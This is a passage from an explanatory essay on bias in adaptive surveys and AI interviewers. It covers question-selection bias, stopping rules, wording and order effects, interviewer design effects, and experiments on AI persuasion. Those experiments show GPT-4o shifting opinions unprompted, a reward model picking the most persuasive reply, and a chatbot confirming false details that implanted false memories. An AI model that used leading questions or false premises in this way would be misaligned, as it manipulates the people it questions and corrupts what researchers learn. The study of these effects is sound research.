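In the example this is ½ × 20 = 10 points. The amount is the same for both values, so it is proportionally larger for the smaller one, at 50% for the wait and 33% for dependents. The system therefore understates how much dependents matter relative to the wait.

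Hauser and Toubia explain the effect when there are many features as a winner's curse. In an auction, the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Here, the system searches a long list of possible questions for the one with the smallest predicted difference. Some predictions are small only because of earlier errors, and the search tends to find those. The respondent's actual answer is then usually larger than predicted, and the correction pushes the estimates up more often than not.

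Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 identical respondents who answered 20 questions each about a laptop bag with ten features. Five of the ten show the pattern:

| Feature | True value | Average estimate | Overestimate | True value in dollars | Estimated value in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 10 | 11.8 | 18% | 15 | 15 |
| Price cut of $30 | 20 | 23.6 | 18% | 30 | 30 |
| Mesh pocket | 50 | 55.4 | 11% | 75 | 70 |
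| Colour | 80 | 88.7 | 11% | 120 | 113 |
| Boot | 100 | 111.6 | 12% | 150 | 142 |

The system overestimates everything in points but underestimates the valuable features in dollars, because it converts points to dollars using the price cut. The price cut is one of the smaller values, so it is overestimated by one of the largest proportions. A company that could add the boot for $145 would wrongly decide against it.

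Further simulations supported the explanation. The bias disappeared when the program stopped looking for balanced pairs, and when the researchers kept the same questions but drew new errors for the answers. The bias grew over roughly the first 20 questions and then levelled off. Hauser and Toubia warn that this growth could easily be mistaken for the real changes in respondents' values that Boerstler and colleagues were looking for.

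The evidence from real buyers is weaker. In an earlier experiment, 80 people answered adaptive questions about a laptop bag and 88 answered a fixed set. The adaptive estimates were about 40% higher on average. The estimated value of a handle was about $28 from the adaptive questions and $16 from the fixed ones, so only the adaptive estimate implied that a $20 handle would sell. But the two groups were different people. The theory also predicts a larger proportional increase for less valuable features, and the difference was not significant. Hauser and Toubia call the comparison only suggestive. They also estimate that people's answers contained 16% more error in the adaptive version, which counts against the hope that difficult questions make people answer more carefully.

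Another distortion can appear when researchers pool answers from different people, even when the answers contain no errors. Suppose the values people place on a long wait and on dependents vary independently, each spread evenly between 10 and 50 points, with an average of 30. A system that asks each person directly about whichever matters less to them will collect answers that average only 23.3, because the people who answer about waiting are mostly those who care little about it. In Hauser and Toubia's simulation of this effect, pooled estimates were 41% too low. The two biases push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

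These results apply to questions about how strongly someone prefers an option. The kidney surveys ask only which patient should get the kidney. Hauser and Toubia found no significant bias when they simulated a different adaptive method that used choices of that kind, but later work on incomplete records found that results from choices can also be biased.

### When the analysis can ignore how the questions were chosen

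Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied that the bias is real but need not affect the conclusions from a completed survey. Their argument rests on the likelihood, which is the probability of the collected data for each possible set of values w. If xₜ is question number t and yₜ is the answer to it, an adaptive survey has the likelihood

P(all the data | w) = product over t of P(yₜ | xₜ, w) × P(xₜ | earlier questions and answers).

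The second factor describes how the system picks its questions. The system chooses each question using the earlier questions and answers and never sees the respondent's values, w, so this factor is the same for every possible w and drops out. A Bayesian analysis, which combines the likelihood with a prior (a starting estimate of how common different values are), therefore reaches the same conclusion as it would if someone had written the questions in advance and received the same answers.

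Hauser and Toubia asked what the estimates would average if many people with the same values took the survey, whereas Liu and colleagues asked which values are plausible given one person's answers. Liu and colleagues accept that the average can be wrong, and they give an example in a paper from the conference proceedings of Sawtooth Software (2008), the seller of the disputed program. Simulated respondents with true values of 1 and 2 answered three questions, the third of which depended on the first two answers. An ordinary least-squares fit gave averages of 1.198 and 2.406, both about 20% too high.

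A prior can correct for this distortion. In the example with patients, a system whose prior was that most people value dependents at around 30 points would treat an estimate of 50 as probably inflated and lower it. If the prior describes the population accurately, the corrected estimates are right on average among all the people who gave the same answers.

*Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* (Danaf, Guevara and colleagues, 2020) extended the argument to choices and stated its assumptions. The first questions must not depend on the respondent's values. The analysis must include every answer that influenced a later question. The response model must be correct. People's preferences must stay stable, unless the model describes how they change.

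The researchers used a simulation to test the requirement to keep every answer. In it, 10,000 simulated people each chose between transport subscriptions on 16 menus. The first two menus were random, and a recommendation system filled the rest based on each person's earlier choices. The true average value of including public transport was 1.00. An analysis of the first four menus estimated it at 0.96, but using only the third and fourth raised the estimate to 1.33, and using only the third raised it to 1.91. The recommendation system had used the omitted choices to offer people what they liked, and the analysis could not account for this without those choices. Adding more menus gradually reduced the error.

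Danaf and colleagues say that Hauser and Toubia found a bias in their simulation because they left out the opening questions the program used to choose its pairs. That can't be the whole explanation, because least squares still overestimates both values in Liu and colleagues' three-question example, which keeps every answer. An accurate result from a short interview requires both a complete record of the questions and answers and a suitable method of analysis.

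AI systems can easily lose part of the record. An AI interviewer might summarise the start of a long conversation and base later questions on details that the summary omits. An assistant might choose its questions using a person's past chats while the developer analyses only the new answers. A developer can avoid these problems by storing everything. The other assumptions are harder to satisfy for moral questions, because nobody knows the correct response model and people may change how they decide from day to day. The likelihood argument is mathematically sound, but it does not prevent the failures that Keswani and colleagues simulated.

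### Values that never come up

A system cannot learn about a value that its hypothesis class leaves out. Suppose a respondent believes that someone who once donated a kidney should have priority if they later need one, but the system describes patients only by years of life, waiting time and dependents. A question has expected information gain only if the hypotheses predict different answers to it. None of these hypotheses includes past donation, so they all predict the same answer to a question about it, and the expected gain is zero. The system never asks the question, and past donation ends up with no weight, just as if the respondent had considered it and found it irrelevant.

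The system's measure of uncertainty doesn't show that a value is missing. With each answer, the system becomes more confident about the weights of the three features in its model. A stopping rule based on that confidence may end the interview before the missing value could come up in any other way.

Keswani and colleagues ran tests in which simulated respondents used features that the learner didn't have. As the number of missing features grew, predictions became less accurate and the advantage of active learning over random questions shrank.

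An omitted value can also distort the weights of other features. Suppose respondents care about whether a patient has young children, but the survey shows only each patient's age. They may choose a 35-year-old over a 65-year-old because they reasonably guess that the younger patient is more likely to have young children. The system will then give weight to youth itself and favour a childless 35-year-old over a 45-year-old with three small children, which is the opposite of what the respondents wanted. An open-ended question would let them mention children, although the system would still need a way to add the new feature to its model.

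### Asking until the answer is yes

The decision to stop can be enough to change a result. If a person says yes with probability p each time, and the answers are independent, the chance of getting at least one yes in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If someone is evenly split, asking up to three times until they say yes raises the chance of a yes from 50% to 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. A system can end up repeating questions selectively without preferring any particular answer. For instance, it might double-check only answers that differ from its predictions, so each repeat gives the predicted answer another chance.

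Repeated asking can also get people with a clear leaning to give the opposite answer. On the controversial pair described earlier, participants departed from their usual choice 14% of the time. If someone with that rate usually picks patient A, a system that keeps asking until they pick B will get that answer within three tries 36% of the time, and within five tries 53% of the time. With an easy pair, where people change their answer about 1% of the time, it would get B within three tries 3% of the time, so repeated asking has more influence on questions where people are torn.

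Real answers are not independent when the questions come close together, because people remember what they just said. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants saw a window for confirming each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. The calculation fits better when days pass between the questions, or when the system disguises the repeat by changing the order or an irrelevant detail.

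The damage from the stopping rule also depends on how the system counts the answers. Suppose it asks each person up to three times, stopping at that person's first yes. In one population, everyone is undecided and says yes half the time. In another, half the people always say yes and the rest always say no. The correct result is 50% yes in both.

| What the system counts | Everyone is undecided | Half always say yes, half always say no |
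|---|---|---|
| Each person's last answer | 87.5% yes | 50% yes |
| Each person's share of yes answers, averaged | 66.7% yes | 50% yes |
| All answers added together | 50% yes | 25% yes |
| Each person's first answer | 50% yes | 50% yes |

Adding all the answers together works for the undecided population because the stopping rule drops out of the likelihood, which follows from Liu and colleagues' argument. It fails badly for the divided population because it counts each person who says no three times and each person who says yes only once. Keeping the full record helps only if the response model also fits the people who answered. Using only first answers gives the correct result in both cases, since the system collects them before the stopping rule takes effect, but it can't distinguish an undecided population from a divided one.

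A system that stops asking once it is confident enough can mistake indecision for a firm preference. Suppose a system assumes that everyone prefers one of two patients and picks the preferred one 86% of the time. It repeats the comparison until one patient is ahead by two answers. Under its assumption, the leading patient is then the preferred one with probability 0.86² / (0.86² + 0.14²) = 97%. Boerstler and colleagues point out that some people who change their answers may be indifferent between the two patients. Such a person answers at random, and one patient will still eventually get ahead by two, after four answers on average. The system then reports, with 97% confidence, a preference the person doesn't have. Requiring a lead of four makes this worse, because the system collects 16 answers on average and then reports the false preference with 99.9% confidence.

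## How wording, order and the interviewer change answers

People can answer differently when the same choice is described in two ways, even if both descriptions are accurate. Their answers to identical wording can also change with the preceding question or the interviewer. Survey researchers measure these effects with split-ballot experiments, in which randomly chosen groups get different versions of a question. *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, explains that random assignment should make the groups essentially alike, so a significant difference between their answers must come from the questions. With 500 people in each group and opinion evenly divided, chance alone rarely produces a gap of more than about six percentage points.

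These experiments can show that a wording changes answers, but not which wording comes closest to what people think.

### Leading questions

A leading question makes one answer more likely whatever the respondent thinks, often by giving a reason for one side and none for the other. It probably works best on topics people have thought little about, because they have few reasons of their own to weigh against the one in the question.

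The polling company YouGov tested this on the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty on which few Britons have a strong opinion. Each respondent saw one of three versions, chosen at random:

| Version | For leaving | For staying |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: the UK should leave, so that it can better control who enters | 38% | 41% |
| Agree or disagree: the UK should remain, so that everyone's rights have legal protection | 21% | 61% |
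| Should the UK withdraw or stay? | 20% | 48% |

Including a reason for leaving in the question nearly doubled support for leaving. Including a reason for staying raised support for staying by 13 points, almost entirely among people who would otherwise not have taken a side. Both leading versions also asked people to agree or disagree, unlike the neutral one, so the reasons may not explain the whole difference.

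A series of questions can lead people as well. In an episode of the British comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, a civil servant explains how a pollster could get either result on bringing back national service by asking the right questions first. For *Yes, Prime Minister* (2024), the research company Ipsos put one set of his questions to half of a sample of 2,158 British adults and the other set to the rest:

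| Leading towards national service | Yes | Leading against it | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about young people without jobs? | 52% | Worried about the danger of war? | 63% |
| Worried about rising teenage crime? | 81% | Worried about the growth of armaments? | 73% |
| Is there a lack of discipline in comprehensive schools? | 72% | Is it dangerous to give young people guns and teach them to kill? | 79% |
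| Would young people welcome some authority and leadership? | 59% | Is it wrong to force people to take up arms? | 79% |
| **In favour of** reintroducing national service? | 45% | **Opposed to** reintroducing it? | 48% |

In the first group, 45% supported national service and 38% opposed it, while in the second group 34% supported it and 48% opposed it. A minister could therefore have quoted whichever poll showed more people on their side. But the test can't separate the effect of the earlier questions from that of the final question, which asked the first group about support and the second about opposition, because people tend to say yes. Ipsos doesn't say in its commentary, *Yes Prime Minister, questionnaire design matters*, whether it divided the sample at random.

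An AI interviewer could produce sequences like these by accident. If it begins by following up on each person's worries, it will ask one respondent about crime and discipline and another about war and weapons. When it then asks both about national service in the same neutral words, the earlier questions will have led them in opposite directions, probably towards the side each already favoured. The interviews would then make the public look more divided than it is.

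### Agreement bias

People tend to answer "yes", "true" or "agree" whatever the statement says. Researchers have suggested three reasons: some people have agreeable personalities, some defer to a questioner of higher status, and some use agreement as a shortcut when they don't know what to answer.

Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, measured people's tendency to agree with statements regardless of content, using 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. For each question, respondents saw either a statement or its reverse, chosen at random. If people answered only on content, the share holding a belief would be the same for both versions. On 52 of the 53 questions, the share was higher when people expressed the belief by agreeing than when they expressed it by disagreeing.

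Most of these questions concerned facts and conspiracy theories, many of them unfamiliar to respondents, but a few were close to value questions. In the American survey, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept an election's outcome even if they narrowly lose. Only 52% disagreed with the opposite statement, that candidates need not accept it.

Hill and Roberts describe the two results with a simple model. If v is the share who really hold the view and δ is the agreement bias, then

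v + δ = 80 and v − δ = 52,

which gives v = 66% and δ = 14 points. The model assumes that the bias is equally strong in both directions, which the researchers did not test.

Agreement bias also varies between groups. On questions about political news stories, it was stronger among younger people, people with less education, people less comfortable with numbers, and both strong conservatives and strong liberals. Two groups with the same views could therefore appear to disagree. According to Pew Research Center, the bias is stronger when an interviewer is present than when people fill in a form alone.

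Mentioning the other side isn't enough to remove the tendency to agree. In a second experiment, YouGov asked whether people agreed that the British government was not doing enough to help Ukraine, and 22% did. Adding "or disagree" to the question gave 24%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When people could choose between "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount", 17% chose "too little". An AI interviewer also invites agreement when it checks its understanding by asking "So fairness matters more to you than efficiency?", even if the question is only meant to be polite.

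### Question order

*Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order* explains that earlier questions affect later answers because the thoughts and feelings they trigger carry over. This can push the answers to two questions further apart (a contrast effect) or bring them closer together (an assimilation effect).

Pew Research Center found a contrast effect in October 2003, when it asked Americans whether gay and lesbian couples should be able to enter legal agreements with the same rights as marriage. Support was 45% when the question came right after one about same-sex marriage and 37% when it did not. Legal agreements presumably looked like a compromise once people had marriage in mind. The order had no significant effect on answers to the marriage question.

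A survey in November 2008, after Barack Obama's election, showed an assimilation effect. The share of respondents who thought Republican leaders should work with Obama was 66% when that question came first, and 81% when it followed a question about whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans. Asking about Republican leaders first lowered the share who thought Democratic leaders should cooperate from 82% to 71%. People seem to feel that they should hold the second party to the same standard they applied to the first.

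Order effects occur in many countries, but they are hard to predict. In *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018) tested two well-known ones on 25,640 people in 12 countries. Both effects occurred where the conditions the researchers had specified in advance were met. But one of them, involving questions about abortion, also appeared in some countries where its condition was not met, which led them to doubt the usual explanation for it. Education made no difference to either effect. By contrast, in *Question order effects*, Höhne and Goerres (2023) found no effect when they varied the order of two questions about solidarity with Germany and with Europe in an online panel of 874 people.

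Pollsters often randomise question order, which spreads order effects evenly across the questions but doesn't remove them. Active learning lacks that protection because the order depends on each person's earlier answers. Suppose younger and older respondents have identical views on legal agreements, but the system usually asks younger people about marriage first. If the effect is as large as in 2003, younger people will appear up to eight points more supportive of legal agreements.

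### Framing a moral choice

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by describing the same choice in different words. In a 2005 Pew Research Center survey, 51% of respondents thought the law should let doctors give dying patients "the means to end their lives". When the question described the same policy as doctors assisting patients "in committing suicide", 44% were in favour. The word "suicide" has associations with despair or wrongdoing that the other description avoids.

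Answers can also change because a question adds information. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action to remove Saddam Hussein, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. People can reasonably give a different answer about a war with more casualties, so this is not purely a framing effect. Framing is harder to separate from information in questions about kidney allocation. Calling a patient "a heavy drinker" rather than listing "five drinks a day" adds no facts but suggests a judgment. Neither wording is obviously neutral, particularly if people form part of their preference while they answer.

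The answer options also affect what people choose. In January 2002, Pew asked whether it was more important for President Bush to focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy. When "the war on terrorism" replaced foreign policy as the alternative, only 33% did. After the 2008 election, 58% of voters who heard a list of five issues said the economy mattered most to their vote, compared with 35% of those who answered in their own words. Of the voters who heard no list, 43% named something other than those five issues. Only 8% of those who heard the list did so, although they were also free to. A system that writes the answer options therefore strongly influences which values people express, even when it lets them give other answers.

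### People who defend answers they didn't give

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people would notice if someone reversed their stated moral opinions. They approached people walking through a park in Sweden, and 160 volunteers rated 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, and the others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether the government should be free to monitor email and internet traffic to combat crime and terrorism.

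The researchers had lightly glued a slip of paper over the statements on the first page. When a participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed the statements underneath, some of which had the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed where they were, so someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed.

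Participants noticed just under half of the reversals, including cases where they mentioned a suspicion only afterwards. Overall, 69% missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. The reversals that people missed had moved their ratings by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so not all of these opinions were mild. Participants who considered their moral opinions strong were no better at noticing the reversals.

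People don't always accept such changes so readily. In *Depolarizing American voters*, a later study of political attitudes, participants corrected 12% of the changes in one experiment and 41% in another, perhaps because the trick was less seamless in the second. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found that people in Argentina were less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. Their voting intentions also did not change, so people can accept a false record of their opinion without giving up the opinion.

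The experiment also suggests that when an AI interviewer summarises a person's view and asks whether the summary is right, a yes is weak evidence that the summary is accurate. After participants read out a reversed statement, Hall and colleagues restated it as a question beginning "so you do agree that", and many participants went on to defend the reversed view.

### Why wording matters most for close calls

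The Bradley–Terry model can include the effect of wording. If g is the difference in utility between options a and b, and w is a push towards a from the wording, then

P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(g + w)).

Without a push, w is zero. A push of 0.4 has very different effects depending on how close the choice is:

| Utility gap g | Chooses a without the push | Chooses a with the push |
|---|---|---|
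| 0 | 50.0% | 59.9% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.8% |

The push changes about 10% of answers when the options are evenly balanced and fewer than 2% when the gap between them is 3.

A push of 0.4 is realistic. If we treat each group in YouGov's experiment as one average respondent and leave out the undecided, including the reason for leaving the Convention is a push of 0.80 compared with the neutral question. By the same method, the two national service sequences differ by 0.49. For the Pew experiments, we count everyone not in favour as opposed. Asking about marriage first is then a push of 0.33, and avoiding the word "suicide" is a push of 0.28. The effect on each individual is probably larger, because averaging over people with different views understates it.

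Active learning can concentrate its questions where wording most influences the answers, because the pairs of options that reveal most about a person's values are often the ones they find hardest to decide between.

Suppose a respondent thinks one extra year on the waiting list is worth eight months of added life, and each month counts for 0.2 units of utility. If sympathetic wording adds 0.4 units in favor of the patient who has waited longer, that equals two more months, so the respondent will seem to value the year at ten months. Asking more questions only makes the system more certain of the wrong number. Random questions with the same wording would eventually lead to ten months too, so active learning doesn't create this error. But active learning does increase the share of answers that are decided by the wording, which matters especially if someone simply counts the answers.

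In the model, wording shifts firm and weak preferences equally. Firm preferences might shift less. Hall and colleagues found that people were more likely to notice a reversal when their original rating was more extreme, but participants missed 31% of reversals of ratings at the very ends of the scale. Reversing an extreme rating also moves it further along the scale, which could make the change easier to notice however firmly the person holds the view.

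### One interviewer, 80,000 interviews

Human interviewers affect answers by misreading questions or by probing in ways that suggest a reply. Their age, sex, race and voice can matter too. Survey organisations try to limit these effects through standardised interviewing, in which interviewers read each question exactly as written, record the answer as given and follow up without hinting at an answer. An AI interviewer that writes its own questions breaks the first of these rules.

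The intra-interviewer correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between interviewers. If ρ is 0.01 on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, one interviewer's results will typically be about five percentage points above or below the average for all interviewers, however many people that interviewer talks to.

Answers collected by the same interviewer share that interviewer's influence, so each one adds less new information. If every interviewer conducts b interviews, the variance of the overall average increases by a factor called the design effect:

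design effect = 1 + (b − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the number of independent interviews that would be equally informative. Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects*, give the example of 50 interviews per interviewer and ρ = 0.02. The design effect is then 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so about half the information is lost. They report that ρ ranges from 0.001 to 0.20 or more, with medians typically below 0.02.

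Interviewers can affect answers much more when the subject is sensitive. *The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers* (Harling, Chanda and colleagues, 2019) analysed a study in Zambia in which 16 interviewers spoke to 965 women. Differences between interviewers accounted for more than 15% of the variation on most topics, ranging from about 4% for the respondent's age to 37% for a depression score. Among women who reported sexual abuse in the past year, an estimated 84% of those who spoke to a female interviewer reported abuse by a client, compared with 42% of those who spoke to a male interviewer. If interviewers account for 15% of the variation (ρ = 0.15) and each conducts about 60 interviews, the design effect is nearly 10, so the 965 interviews would be about as informative as 100 independent ones.

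Now suppose a single interviewer conducts 80,000 interviews, about as many as Claude conducted for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. If ρ = 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 79,999 × 0.01 ≈ 801, and 80,000 / 801 ≈ 100. The interviews carry about as much information as 100 independent ones, and almost all of it comes from the first thousand:

| Interviews by one interviewer | Equivalent independent interviews |
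|---|---|
| 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 99 |
| 80,000 | 100 |

Further interviews by this interviewer would measure more precisely what people tell them, but can't reduce the five-point uncertainty about how this interviewer differs from others. Adding more interviewers could reduce it. Ten interviewers whose effects on answers are independent, each conducting 8,000 interviews, would provide as much information as about 990 independent interviews.

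This calculation treats the interviewer as a random draw from a large group of possible interviewers. For someone who only wants to know what people tell this particular model, its influence isn't an error, and all 80,000 interviews count in full. The result also depends heavily on ρ: the interviews would be worth about 990 independent ones if ρ were 0.001, but only 50 if it were 0.02. Values of ρ from human interviewers may not apply to AI, so researchers have to measure it for AI interviewers directly. A model may behave more consistently than a team of people, but it can also adapt its questions to each respondent. It is also unclear whether one model with ten different sets of instructions counts as one interviewer or ten.

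Researchers can't measure an interviewer's effect on answers if one interviewer collected all the data, because they have no other interviewer to compare. Suppose the interviewer's manner turns an even split of opinion into 60% in favour. With about 100,000 respondents, the usual formula would give a margin of error of about 0.3 points around the wrong figure. Splitting the data into two random halves wouldn't reveal the error, since both halves would contain the same bias and closely agree.

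### Random assignment to interviewers

To measure ρ, researchers randomly assign respondents to interviewers. Each interviewer then talks to a similar mix of people, so differences in their results that are too large to be chance must come from the interviewers.

In-person surveys seldom assign interviewers to households at random. As *Interviewer effects on non-response propensity in longitudinal surveys* explains, an interviewer usually works in one area, and random assignment would be very expensive. But if one interviewer works in a wealthy suburb and another in a poor district, their results will differ even if neither influences anyone. The correlation among results from the same interviewer then reflects differences between areas as well as any interviewer effects, a limitation that *Determinants of unit nonresponse in multi-mode data collection* acknowledges in its own data.

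Random assignment is much easier with AI interviewers, since software can send each respondent to any model. Suppose ten AI interviewers each question 1,000 randomly assigned people about an issue that divides them evenly, and the ten results have a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points. Their variance is 5.2² ≈ 27. Chance alone would account for about 2.5 of that, which leaves 24.5 for differences between interviewers. Dividing 24.5 by 2,500, the total variance of individual answers to an evenly divided yes-or-no question, gives ρ ≈ 0.01.

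Ten interviewers would give only a rough estimate of ρ, the share of variation in answers that comes from differences between interviewers. *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys* examined nine surveys and found that estimates of ρ were unstable even with the 30 to 40 interviewers that most of them used. Researchers studying AI interviewers would also have to vary whatever they want to test, such as the model, its instructions or its tone. If all ten models learned the same sympathetic style from similar training data, they would all bias people's answers in the same direction, and the estimate of ρ could be close to zero even if that bias were large.

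## What experiments show about AI interviewers

Experiments have found that talking with an AI shifts people's stated opinions, even when nobody has told it to persuade them. It is much harder to tell how much of the shift comes from the AI's questions, because most chatbots also praise answers, add facts and argue, and any of these can change what a person says next.

### Opinions after a ten-minute conversation

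Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, asked 616 adults in the UK for their view of feminism on an 11-point scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Participants then did one of four randomly assigned tasks and answered the question again. Three groups spoke aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The model opened by asking which way they leaned and had instructions to keep the conversation going. For two of these groups, the researchers also gave it a position to maintain "if tenable", but never told it to persuade anyone. The control group instead recorded a short statement of their views.

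| Task | Participants | Average change | Estimated effect compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record own views (control) | 164 | −0.22 | – |
| Talk to an AI with no assigned position | 164 | −0.54 | −0.37 |
| Talk to an AI that supports "not far enough" | 151 | −1.13 | −0.96 |
| Talk to an AI that supports "too far" | 137 | +0.18 | +0.38 |

All three effects are statistically significant. The AI with no assigned position moved people towards "not far enough" by about as much as the AI that supported "too far" moved them the other way.

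The estimates in the last column are for someone who started at 5, the midpoint. For someone who started at s, the estimated effect of the AI that supported "not far enough" was

−0.96 − 0.25 × (s − 5).

A person who started at 8 would shift by about 1.7 points, and a person who started at 2 by about 0.2. If the model had no assigned position, the first person would move by about 0.7 points and the second hardly at all, although one of the researchers' alternative analyses did not confirm this difference. If a developer used such conversations to learn what the public thinks and recorded only the final answers, the average would lean slightly towards the model's side. The public would also look more united than it was, because the people who disagreed with the model moved most.

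The control group also moved by 0.22 points without hearing anything from an AI. Putting a view into words, or answering the same question twice, may slightly change a person's answer.

The study covered one topic and one model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, and the researchers measured opinions only immediately after the conversation. They suggest that GPT-4o's training inclined it towards "not far enough". But they also note that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments for "too far", which would have made that side harder for any model.

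### Separating questions from arguments

The conversations with no assigned position are the closest of the four tasks to a neutral interview, but even in these GPT-4o often introduced facts or examples of its own. Frantzi and colleagues used another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check all 452 transcripts for six conversational techniques. It detected this one in 73% of the conversations where GPT-4o had no position, 98% of those where it supported "not far enough" and 88% of those where it supported "too far".

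Another of the six techniques was asking questions that "presuppose a specific premise is true". For example, "What stops employers from treating women fairly?" assumes that employers treat women unfairly. Two people checked the same 19 transcripts by hand, and each found at least one such question in every transcript.

Gemini detected leading questions in more of the conversations where the AI supported "too far" than in those where it supported "not far enough", even though the "too far" conversations shifted opinions less. This doesn't support the idea that leading questions caused the shifts, but it isn't good evidence against it either, because the researchers didn't control how often the AI asked such questions, and Gemini recorded only whether a conversation contained any. The AI's behavior also differed in other ways between the two positions. When it supported "not far enough", it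 addressed the reasons of 83% of the participants who disagreed with it. When it supported "too far", it did so for only 25%, and it hedged and changed the subject more often.

Much larger experiments suggest that information accounts for much of the persuasive effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. They instructed the models to persuade people and measured agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The average effect was 9.4 points. In the feminism experiment, the two assigned positions had an average effect equivalent to 6.7 points on such a scale, without any instruction to persuade.

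Each conversation used one of eight strategies, chosen at random. The most effective was to supply a lot of facts and evidence, which shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The strategy closest to an interview was deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing. It did worse than the basic instruction.

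This result suggests that asking about people's views is a poor use of time for an AI that persuades by argument. It doesn't show that questions have no influence, since the conversations had at most ten turns, and an AI that spent several of them listening had fewer left to present evidence.

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the factual claims in each conversation. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, so if this relationship holds down to zero, the claims account for about 5.6 × 0.3 = 1.7 of the 9.4 points, leaving 7.7. This estimate is rough because the relationship may well be different near zero, but it suggests that much of the effect could come from arguments that contain no checkable facts, from the AI's manner or from its questions.

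Two further comparisons also don't show how much an AI's questions contribute to persuasion. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Asking questions and responding to the answers may have contributed, but a conversation also has room for more arguments. Tailoring the conversation to what the AI knew about a person added only about 0.4 points. This is mildly reassuring about interviewers that learn a lot about their respondents, but it concerns tailored arguments, and tailored questions might have a different effect.

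In one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The size of the effect depends heavily on how a developer trains a model after its initial training on text. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points. The newest models in the study are now well over a year old, so these figures are a poor guide to the exact effect of current models.

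Developers can also train for persuasion directly. Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model that predicted how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the AI generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of two open models. The procedure doesn't distinguish arguments from questions, so it would choose a leading question whenever that scored highest.

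An interviewer that gives people background facts before asking for their judgment may also mislead them, because persuasive claims are often wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies.

### Questions with a false premise

An experiment on memory better separates the effect of questions from that of comments, because some participants got only the questions. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Three groups of 50 then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One was about a camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

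The first of these groups answered the questions on an ordinary form. The second got the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script. The third got them from a chatbot that used GPT-4 to comment on each answer and was instructed to confirm the false details. A control group of 50 answered none of these questions. Everyone then took a memory test, and nearly all took it again a week later. The table shows the share of the five false details that participants remembered as real.

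| Group | Straight away | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions (control) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Questions on a form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Questions from a scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Questions from a chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot raised the immediate rate by 16 percentage points over the control group, and the comments added another 9.6, so the questions accounted for more than half of the effect without any argument or reply. The form and the scripted chatbot did not differ significantly, so there is no clear sign that asking the questions in a chat mattered.

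The control group's rate almost doubled in a week, even though nobody had misled its members before the first test. One possible reason is that the test asked about the false details, such as whether one of the robbers had a tattoo, and so had a small misleading effect of its own.

Some of the chatbot's comments were forceful. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this didn't match the records and that only a few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen it. At the first test, people who had talked to this chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group, and they remained more confident than the control group a week later.

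This is an early result from small groups, and the conditions made participants unusually likely to accept the false details. They thought they were talking to a police chatbot, which may have given it authority. The researchers had also told the chatbot to confirm false information, which a developer who wanted accurate answers would not do.

The experiment also tested memory rather than values. Whether the robbers came by car can be checked against the video, but there is no comparable record of what a person really thinks is fair. The result is most relevant to value questions that contain a factual premise. Suppose a patient's record lists five drinks a day, and an interviewer asks whether "a patient whose drinking ruined his kidneys" should have lower priority. The respondent may then believe that drinking caused the disease, and may judge this patient and later ones accordingly. The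 system would record a view about responsibility that depends partly on a claim the interviewer made up.

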